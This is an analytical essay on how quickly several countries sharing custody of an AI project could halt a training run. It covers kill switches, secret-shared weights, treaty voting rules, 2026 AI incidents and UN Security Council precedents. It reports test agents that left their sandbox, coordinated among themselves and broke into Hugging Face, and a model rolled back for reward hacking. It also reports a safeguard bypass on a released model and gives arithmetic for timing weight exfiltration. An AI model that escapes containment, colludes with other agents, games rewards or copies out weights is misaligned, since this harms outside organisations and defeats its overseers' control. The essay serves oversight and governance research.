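# How fast could several countries together halt an AI training run in an emergency?

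## What split custody is and what a halt has to do

Under split custody, several countries divide one AI project's data centres, keys or model weights among themselves so that none can run the project alone. A country that holds one of these parts is a custodian. The idea comes from proposals for multinational AI development, and it appeals to governments that fear a partner might take the whole project for itself. A halt is an order or mechanism that stops a training run, for hours or for good. Split custody may make a halt slow, and the delay depends on who must agree to it and how long they take.

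One reason for countries to share an AI project is cost. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%, and they think a single leading model may cost several billion dollars by 2028. A mid-sized country that cannot pay this alone can rent foreign systems, whose owners may restrict or cut off the service, or it can use less AI and fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues propose that such countries pool their data centres. But if one country hosted all the machines, its government could send in officials and keep the result, so the natural solution is to spread the machines over several countries.

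### Inside a training run

A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and training sets them. At each step, computers run a batch of data through the model, calculate which way to adjust each weight so that the model would have done slightly better, and make the adjustments. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that draws 10 gigawatts and takes about 1.8 million steps in 100 days, or one about every five seconds. Anyone with all the weights and enough computers can use the model or train it further without anyone else's permission. Hardware fails often at this scale, so operators regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimiser's state from which the run can resume. A halt that only stops the chips leaves these checkpoints in place.

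A training run can be spread over many sites. Epoch AI's example uses sites beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, linked by a 4,800 km fibre network. Each site has a copy of the weights and works on part of the batch. The sites then exchange results and all make the same change to their copies. Companies already do something similar, over distances they have not published. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models whose developers combined several data centres. It calls such runs "distributed" because one body coordinates them, and keeps "decentralised" for runs that have no coordinator and use computers contributed by a community. A project under split custody would be distributed in this sense, so a government would at least have somebody to order to stop.

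The physical part of obeying that order is quick. A signal crosses Epoch AI's whole network in about 24 milliseconds, far less time than one training step takes. A run that stops cleanly loses only the work since its last checkpoint. If a shared halt is slow, it will mostly be because people take time to notice the problem and agree on what to do.

### One concrete design: "Intelsat for AGI"

Most proposals for a multinational project are too general to test on this point. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, is an exception. The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposed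 project is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat's member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, and a private American company managed it for the first 15 years.

The new body would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would not train frontier models outside the project without its approval. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Two safeguards are meant to prevent the United States from taking the result for itself. The data centres would have kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights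 and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree and any four could block it.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition, suggests in its footnotes using Shamir's Secret Sharing or something similar for the second device. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a polynomial of degree five. The project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the decryption key, and give each founder one other point on it. Any six founders could combine their points to reconstruct the polynomial and calculate the key, but five would learn nothing about it, because for every possible key there is a polynomial that passes through their five points.

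The draft treaty text at the end of the note covers membership, benefits, voting, the location of the computers and the ownership of the models, but not kill switches or weight shares. Neither that text nor the summary of the design states whether one member may use a kill switch alone, which is the most important question for a halt. "Access" could mean nine separate switches, or one switch that needs several keyholders. It is also unclear whether a switch would reach every data centre or only those on its holder's territory, and whether it would cut the power or destroy the chips. Forethought concedes in a footnote that "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this", and mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and may destroy its own at any time if it thinks that others are breaking the agreement. That variant lets one country act alone, but only on its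 own hardware. It is also a poor tool for an emergency that may turn out to be a false alarm, because the destruction can't be undone.

In a vote to halt training, votes would follow equity. The United States holds 52%, the other eight founders together hold 15%, and countries in good standing (those that refrain from frontier training of their own) hold 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale to other members. Under the treaty text, "major decisions" need two thirds of the votes, and everything else needs a simple majority. The list of major decisions includes the choice of developer, limits on the values the AI should have, deployment, the release of weights and the enforcement of the project's agreements, but not a halt to training.

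By default, a halt needs a simple majority of the vote, which the United States holds on its own. It can order a halt that every other member opposes or block one that they all want, since the others have 48% between them. The decision therefore takes as long as the US government needs to make it.

The United States can block any decision that needs a two-thirds vote, but it normally cannot pass one alone. It is 14.7 percentage points short, and the other eight founders hold 15 points, so the nine together have 67%, just enough to pass. If the eight have equal shares and one of them doesn't vote in favor, the United States and the other seven have only 65.1% and need votes from outside the group.

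Companies may buy the equity that is for sale, but they get no votes with it. If companies bought all 23 points, only 77 would carry votes, and the American share of these would be 52/77, or 67.5%, which is enough for major decisions too. The same is true at the outset if unsold equity carries no votes. The summary of the design includes a safeguard, which is that two thirds of the founding members must also agree to any major decision, but the treaty text leaves it out.

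Two provisions might still bring a halt under the two-thirds rule. One is the entry for enforcement, if the halt is a response to a breach of the agreement. The other requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy, which ties further development to safety conditions and needs a supermajority's approval. Members could write the conditions for a halt into that policy beforehand so that they wouldn't need to vote during the emergency. Forethought does not specify the policy's contents.

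### Hard to seize, slow to stop

Suppose that *k* custodians must consent before the project can run, and *s* must consent before it stops. Split custody sets *k* high so that a government that wants to seize the project has to win over or coerce *k* − 1 others. If all the custodians are asked to halt the project at the same moment, it stops when the *s*-th one agrees. Requiring all nine to agree makes the halt as slow as the slowest custodian and lets any one of them block it. If one is enough, the project can stop as soon as the first custodian agrees, but any custodian can also stop it, and keep it stopped, over an unrelated dispute such as tariffs.

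*k* and *s* need not be equal, and a designer could well want a high *k* with a low *s*. But if a halted project has to unlock its checkpoints again to restart, it must meet the rule for running again. Under Forethought's weight shares, any four founders could then make a one-day pause permanent. Four of the smaller founders would hold about 7.5% of the equity, if the eight divide their 15% evenly.

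### Stopping the run and stopping a site

A kill switch's effect also depends on how the sites train together. In ordinary lock-step training, every site must finish its part before any can continue, so one custodian who cuts the power at home stalls the whole run. That gives even a small country considerable leverage, although perhaps not for long. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes existing "elastic" methods that regroup the working machines and continue training with fewer. In the paper's simulations, regrouping takes tens of seconds.

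Lock-step training across oceans would be hard in any case. Epoch AI's example needs links of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, thirty times the capacity of the transatlantic MAREA cable. A project with sites in Europe, North America and Asia would therefore have reason to use methods that communicate less, and a single switch would be much less effective at halting a run that used them. In the method that Douillard and his colleagues at Google developed, each group of machines, or learner, trains its own copy of the model. A central synchroniser collects pieces of these copies, merges them and sends the result back. It waits only for a minimum number of learners, which was one in most of the experiments. When a learner drops out, the others go on, and it catches up when it returns. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that training continued after the loss of entire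 learners, and that the team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions. The leading models are much larger, so how the method behaves at full scale has yet to be shown. But it is designed to keep a run going when parts of it fail, so if one custodian used a kill switch, the other learners would continue as they would after a hardware fault.

The coordinator could instead end the joint run by switching off the synchroniser, but this would not necessarily stop the sites. In the algorithm described by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, a learner never waits for the synchroniser, so if it receives nothing, it keeps training its own copy of the model. Kryś and colleagues cite INTELLECT-1, a run over the internet whose participants synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A site in such a run could train for that long without any sign that the others had stopped.

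Stopping a site that carries on with what it holds is a separate job from stopping the joint run, and a harder one. In the kind of training described here, each site has a full copy of the weights. If all eight of Forethought's other founders shut down the data centres on their own soil, the United States would still have half of the computers and the whole model. Weight shares would help only if the copy on American soil were useless without them, but the chips need the weights in usable form during training. Hardware might one day enforce custody even during training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) treats this as a research goal and warns that even the most advanced protected computing environments rely on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if an attacker compromises it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping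 weights in very few places, and adds that security against the most capable states could take many years to build. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with spreading data centres over the founders' territories.

Some designs end joint control once the model is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes an option in which an allied project sends its finished weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. Each country could then continue on its own, and an emergency halt would require stopping every licensee separately.

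### Timing a halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. They have in mind a worldwide moratorium, which is much larger than stopping one project, but their term is a useful reminder that the physical switch is the smallest part of a halt. They leave several questions to further research, including what a suitable emergency plan would look like.

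*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2025), an article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, divides response time into the time taken to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and implement them, and applies this division to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Suppose a model in training starts to behave dangerously at nine on Monday morning. An engineer notices at three in the afternoon, the custodians agree on a halt at noon on Tuesday, and the chips are idle ten minutes later. Recognition took six hours, decision 21 hours and implementation ten minutes, so a faster switch could save ten minutes at most. The scheme also covers how precise and how binding a measure is, which matters because an organisation can always look quick by issuing a vague appeal.

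The rules of a shared project have the most effect on the decision interval. The worst case is a standing veto, a lasting power that lets one party block the project, or block a halt, for as long as it likes. Each holder of a joint bank account that needs both signatures has such a veto. With pre-delegated authority, by contrast, the members let an official or a small body act without a fresh vote, as a swimming club lets its lifeguard clear the pool without consulting the committee. The official or body still has to judge the danger before acting.

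A standing trigger removes more of the discretion. It is a rule, agreed in advance, under which a stated event or notice sets off a measure unless a further decision stops it. For example, a school might close whenever the bus company reports icy roads by six in the morning, unless the head teacher decides otherwise. The silence procedure is similar, except that a proposed measure takes effect unless enough members object by a deadline. A friend who writes "I'm booking the table at noon unless two of you complain" is using one. An automatic tripwire leaves no decision on whether to stop. The activity stops when a measured value passes a set limit, as a fuse cuts the current when too much flows through it.

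In a fuse, recognition, decision and action together take a fraction of a second, but a fuse can blow because too many appliances are running as well as because of a dangerous fault. Any fast mechanism risks a false halt, triggered when there is no emergency. The harm from a false halt depends a good deal on how easily the project can restart, which is one argument for halts that expire by themselves. A tripwire also has to measure something, and it is far from obvious what that should be in a training run.

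## The AI emergencies of 2026 and how long the stops took

A halt is fast enough if recognition, decision and implementation together take less time than the harm does. That time is hard to estimate in the abstract, but companies and governments had to stop advanced AI systems quickly several times in 2026, and the dates of some of these stops are public. A single firm or government acted each time, and most of the stops were of a released product or a test, not a training run. They are still useful for comparison, because a council of custodians that had to hold a new vote would probably decide more slowly than a single firm or government did.

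### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the public behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Three days later, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw both.

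This hour-by-hour account comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which its researchers got round the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but failed. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing an unspecified "national security threat". The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

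Recognition therefore took about two days from the release, the decision roughly one day from Amazon's call, and implementation a little over four and a half hours. The 90-minute deadline would have run out at 2:30 p.m., but the legally binding order came almost three hours later. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, relays a different account by Politico, in which the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the models within 24 hours, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the call only after about 75 minutes. In both accounts, officials asked first and issued the order when the company would not agree, so they spent a good part of the decision time on persuasion. Custodians would lose time in the same way if they tried to persuade a reluctant operator to pause before ordering it to.

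The order barred foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including the majority whom the order did not mention. A shared project could have the same problem. For example, if the custodians wanted to suspend only a model's access to outside tools and the operator had not built a control for that, they would have to stop the whole run. In this episode, one government also withdrew a system from the whole world without asking any other, much as the United States could halt Forethought's proposed project.

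Anthropic complied but objected. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. The administration's complaint was mostly about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have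 fixed the problem or paused access. Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) claimed that it had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

On the public evidence, the stop looks more like a false halt than a narrow escape. Anthropic, which is an interested party, later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit them. Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, also notes in *The Law of Stop* that the government never disclosed a specific security finding.

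Lifting the stop took much longer than imposing it. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (also reported by Bove, 2026, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Users had been without Fable 5 for about eighteen days. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

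Aviation has a similar imbalance, on a larger scale. Perez recounts how China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, after two fatal crashes, followed by the European regulator on 12 March and the American one, the last of the main regulators to act, on 13 March. The American prohibition lasted until November 2020, when the regulator had specified the repairs each aircraft needed. The regulators held no joint vote. Such a quick halt across several jurisdictions was possible because each regulator could act alone within its own airspace.

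### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The test measured how well models could attack computer systems, so OpenAI had disabled some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated with each other, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

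The first chance to stop came well before the attack, with an alert on 27 June that OpenAI's August technical report describes. Responders traced the unusual activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI took it offline, added some mitigations and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

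Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection and response to "earlier this week" and attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know whose system it was. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its own data. Another internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators back to the test, and on 20 July they found evidence connecting it with Hugging Face's attacker. OpenAI stopped the active tests that day. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on 21 July and credited Hugging Face's security team with stopping the activity at their end.

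OpenAI took 12 days to recognize the problem, counting from the agents' first access to the internet, or 23 days counting from the alert in June. Once the company understood what was happening, it decided within hours. Implementation is harder to time, because it depends on what counts as finished. The tests stopped on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that all work involving the model's family had shut down. But the company did not stop all training and use of the model and its derivatives until 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint still in use. OpenAI was a single company that owned the model and needed nobody's permission. In a project under split custody, somebody would have to run the same search in every country, and the custodians would have to believe each other's answers.

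Hugging Face's defences stopped the attack on its systems, but only OpenAI, which was running the agents, could shut them down. On 19 July, six days after the compromise ended, agents in further tests were still gaining new privileges inside OpenAI's own network.

The June alert is perhaps the most instructive case for anyone designing a halt. The monitoring worked, and people who could recommend a stop looked at the evidence but judged a stop unnecessary. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Perez describes a much simpler failure of the same kind at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man lay caught at the bottom of an escalator while riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, though anyone was allowed to. He died ten days later. Pre-delegated authority removes the need for a vote, but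 whoever holds it must still be willing to use it.

The people who notice what an agent is doing may also be in a different country from the people who can stop it. According to VOA, the American international broadcaster, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In such a case, recognition is complete only when the developer and the affected government have reached each other, and neither can be sure of doing so quickly.

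Some of the year's other stops came closer to a halt in training. In August Anthropic disclosed two that it had not made public at the time, and Perez lists both. In February it had rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its tasks are scored. In April it had frozen some of the environments in which its models learn by trial and error. Also in August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. These measures were limited, and each company could take them without consulting anyone. Late disclosure could be a problem for a shared project,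 because its custodians could not help decide on a rollback that they learned about six months later.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

A handful of cases from one summer might be unusual, but Perez has studied a much larger set from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms from AI. He took 1,480 incidents from a May 2026 snapshot and used 80 to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by whether the AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped it, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed beforehand. After he excluded incidents in which the AI was incidental, 1,213 remained.

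Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, about 80%. Private organisations withdrew their own systems in 76 of the 241 stops. Government agencies were responsible for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Technical cut-offs triggered inside the system, which most people imagine when they hear "kill switch", account for the other 32.

In 340 of the cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something essential was missing, which was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. Treaty designers can supply authority more easily than engineering, but among agents and other highly autonomous systems, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. These numbers are small, and half of the technical gaps involve vehicles, so they are only a weak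 guide to what would be missing in a training run.

The 80% figure also needs caution because the database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that quietly prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. Perez also counts a system withdrawn after the harm is complete as not stopped. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60%, and when Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. The large share of cases with missing legal authority depends partly on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. The snapshot also predates the events of June and July. The study is decent evidence that often nobody is clearly responsible for stopping a system, but it offers little evidence on speed because none of its three questions covers how long a stop took.

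His survey of the law supports the same point. Of forty laws, standards and corporate frameworks on AI, seven contain binding requirements about stopping. Only three of these (the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one) provide for stopping a running system, and the EU act leaves the decision to the companies and human overseers who use it. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but this power concerns the model's availability on the market. None of the binding provisions that Perez describes is aimed at a training run. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down training as well as finished models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

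The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of this gap in the United States. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, with one cosponsor. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off access to it and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after defined incidents, so the bill would give one official in one country this authority in advance. As of 4 October, the date of Perez's revised paper, the bill had gone to a House subcommittee and had not become law.

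### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments have also begun to plan how to warn each other. In September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the accompanying talks would begin by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

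Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a notice through such a channel would be an agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff.

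In mid-November the channel was still under development. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that the Treasury released on 11 November. The remarks gave neither a starting date nor a procedure for handling alerts. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Trump said afterwards that both favoured at least minimal safety measures but that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent emphasised an understanding about human involvement in military decisions. That understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's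 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

If the channel comes into use, it could shorten the time recognition takes. Four days passed between Hugging Face's public disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible, and the gap could easily be longer between two rival states. But a country that receives a notice is not obliged to stop anything, so the decision would take as long as before.

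### How much time different emergencies leave

A time budget here is the time from the first sign that somebody could act on until a halt would be too late to prevent the main harm. For the attack on Hugging Face, the budget was three days if the first usable sign was the agents' internet access on 8 July, or two weeks if it was the alert on 27 June, and OpenAI exceeded it in either case.

The government demanded action on Fable 5 within 90 minutes and accepted about nine hours, but no public evidence establishes how soon an attacker could have used the bypass to do serious damage, or whether one could have at all. The deadline is evidence of how worried officials were, but only indirect evidence of how much time they had.

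Other time budgets have to be calculated or guessed. Suppose someone, or the model itself, starts copying a shared model's weights to a computer outside the project. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and under three minutes at 100 gigabits per second. If the operator has capped outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, copying takes about 44 hours. The custodians would then have almost two days to decide on a halt, provided someone noticed at the start and the thief could not get around the cap.

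A body that needs a day to convene could act in time in the slower emergencies in the table below. In the fastest ones, people or devices would need the power to stop the run before the emergency began. Proposals for tripwires in training are meant to meet that need.

| Kind of emergency | Time it leaves | Observed or conjecture | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in training takes a single irreversible action in the outside world | Seconds | Conjecture | No known case sets the figure; one command may be enough |
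| Someone copies the weights out over a fast connection | About 3 to 27 minutes | Conjecture | Arithmetic for a trillion weights at 100 and 10 gigabits per second |
| Someone copies the weights out over a connection capped at 100 megabits per second | About 44 hours | Conjecture | The same arithmetic, if the cap holds |
| Someone finds a way round a released model's safeguards | Hours or more | Conjecture; the 90-minute demand and the one-day decision are reported | Axios and Anthropic for the times; the danger itself is in dispute |
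| Agents under test reach the internet and attack another organisation | 3 days from internet access, 14 from the first alert | Observed, in one case | OpenAI's dates for June and July |
| A developer suspects a dangerous capability in a model that it has isolated | Weeks | Conjecture | OpenAI continued to develop Astra under tighter controls, as Perez reports |

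## The UN Security Council: same-day resolutions and blocked ones

The UN Security Council has reached decisions within a day several times, which would be fast enough for the slower AI emergencies. In other crises, under much the same rules, it took months or never acted.

### Meetings, votes and the veto

The United Nations Charter makes the Council responsible for international peace and security "in order to ensure prompt and effective action". Every UN member must carry out the Council's decisions, which can include trade embargoes and military action. Each of the Council's 15 members must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so nobody has to travel to an emergency meeting. The United Nations' *Chapter I*, which sets the rules on meetings, allows the Council's president to call one at any time and requires the president to do so if any Council member asks.

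Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which all UN members sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes, but any permanent member can defeat it by voting against it. The Charter requires the "concurring votes of the permanent members", but in practice the Council doesn't treat an abstention as a veto. Under the same rules, five of the fifteen custodians of a shared AI project would each hold a veto.

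The veto doesn't apply to procedural votes, including votes on the agenda, so any nine members can have a crisis discussed. Binder and Golub (2020), in *Civil conflict and agenda-setting speed in the United Nations Security Council*, note that the Council took up Zimbabwe in 2005 and Myanmar in 2006, although China and Russia voted against doing so both times. Permanent members could once get around this with a "double veto", first vetoing the claim that a question was procedural and then vetoing the question itself. Lundgren and Klamberg (2022), in *Selective Attention*, report that nobody has used it since 1959, because of an informal agreement among the five permanent members.

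### Korea, June 1950

North Korean troops attacked South Korea at about 4 a.m. on 25 June 1950, which was 3 p.m. on Saturday 24 June in New York. The U.S. Department of State's *The outbreak of hostilities in Korea* shows that the American ambassador's first telegram arrived at 9:26 p.m. By 2 a.m. officials in Washington had approved a draft resolution and a request for a Council meeting, according to an editorial note on Secretary of State Dean Acheson's telegram *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea*. At 3 a.m. an American diplomat read the request to the UN Secretary-General over the telephone.

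The UN Security Council convened at 2 p.m. on a Sunday, according to the record of its *473rd Meeting* (1950). Members first changed the agenda item's title from "Aggression" to "Complaint of aggression". Shortly before 6 p.m. they adopted *Security Council resolution 82* (1950) by nine votes to none, with Yugoslavia abstaining.

Recognition took about six and a half hours, and the decision took another twenty and a half. Eleven of those hours passed between the request and the start of the Council's meeting. The debate and vote took less than four hours.

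This resolution called on North Korea to withdraw to the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, but North Korea fought on. Two days later, *Security Council resolution 83* (1950) recommended that UN members help the South repel the attack. It passed by seven votes to one, and a resolution needed seven votes in what was then a Council of eleven. President Truman had announced American air and naval support earlier that day, so the resolution gave international backing to a response the United States had begun on its own. American ground troops first fought on 5 July.

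Both resolutions passed because the Soviet seat was empty. The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, had walked out in January when Nationalist China's representative took the chair, Time magazine reported that summer. The Nationalists had lost the mainland to the Communists but kept China's seat. According to a Soviet document published by the History and Public Policy Program, Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the American ambassador in Moscow that the Council could not make legally valid decisions while the Communist government was excluded.

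Stalin (1950), in *Letter from Filipov to Soviet Ambassador in Prague*, claimed that the Soviet Union had stayed away deliberately, to deprive the Council's decisions of legitimacy and give the Americans a free hand to commit more foolishness. But he was writing two months later to reassure an ally who had questioned the policy, and he dated the withdrawal to 27 June, five months after the actual walkout. He may have been justifying a mistake after the fact. The Soviet Union's return in August, when it also took its turn in the presidency, allowed it to veto further measures.

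An AI project would need its own rule for absent custodians. If absence counts as a refusal, a country can block a halt by not responding. One option, based on the Korean precedent, is to count only the votes cast, but the others could then also act while one custodian was cut off by accident.

### Other fast decisions

Iraq invaded Kuwait in the early hours of 2 August 1990, and on the same day the Council demanded its immediate withdrawal in Resolution 660. Fourteen members voted in favour and Yemen did not take part. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier, but by then it was cooperating with the United States and voted for the resolution. Iraq did not withdraw, so the Council imposed a trade embargo on 6 August and on 29 November authorised force if Iraq had not left by 15 January. The air campaign began on 17 January, and Iraqi troops were out of Kuwait at the end of February,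 almost seven months after the first resolution.

The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council unanimously condemned them in Resolution 1368 and recognised the right of self-defence. It placed no detailed obligations on states until 28 September, when Resolution 1373 required every country to freeze terrorists' funds and report on its progress within 90 days.

In Libya, protests began in Benghazi on 15 February 2011. Binder and Golub count six days between the uprising becoming an armed conflict and the Council's first formal meeting on it. On 26 February the Council adopted Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo and froze the ruling family's assets. On 17 March it adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised force to protect civilians, and air strikes began two days later. Russia and China could have vetoed the March resolution but abstained.

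### A slow decision and a blocked one

On 23 March 2020, twelve days after the World Health Organization (WHO) called COVID-19 a pandemic, the UN Secretary-General appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries at war could fight the disease. Hardly anyone on the Security Council opposed the idea, but China wanted the resolution to mention the WHO, and the United States, which blamed the WHO for its handling of the outbreak, refused. The United States blocked a compromise text in May. On 1 July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2532, which did not mention the WHO. The Council demanded a general ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, but set no penalty for those who ignored the resolution.

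During those 100 days, the threat of a veto kept the text from a vote, though nobody cast one. A count of vetoes therefore understates how often the veto power delays a decision.

The Security Council was already holding an emergency session on Ukraine on the evening of 23 February 2022, New York time, when President Putin announced the invasion. Russia held the Council's presidency that month. Ukraine invoked its right under the Charter to bring the matter to the Council, which led to a debate and a vote, as Lundgren and Klamberg describe. On 25 February, eleven members supported a draft resolution demanding Russia's withdrawal. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

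| Crisis | First meeting | First vote on a resolution | Later or binding measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | 23 hours after the attack | About 27 hours; adopted | Recommendation of military help after 3 days |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Same day | Same day; adopted | Embargo after 4 days; authority to use force after 119 |
| Attacks of September 2001 | Next day | Next day; adopted | Duty to freeze terrorists' funds after 17 days |
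| Libya, 2011 | 6 days after the uprising became an armed conflict | 11 days after the first protests; adopted | Embargo in the first resolution; air strikes 21 days later |
| COVID-19 ceasefire, 2020 | 17 days after the appeal, by closed video conference | 100 days; adopted | No means of enforcement |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Already in session | Next day; vetoed | None against Russia |

### How long conflicts wait for a first meeting

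The Council takes up famous crises like these quickly. Binder and Golub studied a much broader set: 276 episodes from 145 civil conflicts between 1990 and the start of 2017. An episode began when a conflict reached 25 deaths a year, and they measured the time from then until the Council first held a formal meeting about it. The Council held such a meeting for just under 30% of the episodes, or roughly 80. It took more than ten years to meet about the war in Uganda, and about twenty to meet about the war between northern and southern Sudan.

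The average wait was just over three years. This figure is too low, because it treats the conflicts that were still waiting when the study ended as if they had reached the agenda on that day. To find out what made a difference, Binder and Golub used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. It estimates a hazard rate, which here is the chance that a conflict still off the agenda will reach it in the next short interval. Their model, the Cox model, multiplies a baseline hazard that all conflicts share by a factor for each characteristic:

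*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

The *x*'s are the characteristics of the conflict and the *b*'s are their estimated effects. For a conflict in a country that borders a permanent member, *b* is −1.621, and exp(−1.621) is about 0.2. So if a conflict elsewhere had a 10% chance of reaching the agenda in the next month, an otherwise similar one in a country bordering a permanent member would have about a 2% chance.

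Other ties to the permanent members had similar effects. If two or more of them were allied with the country at war, the hazard fell by about 70%. A single ally made no difference for the first six months and then reduced the hazard by 63%. Large arms sales by permanent members slowed a conflict's progress.

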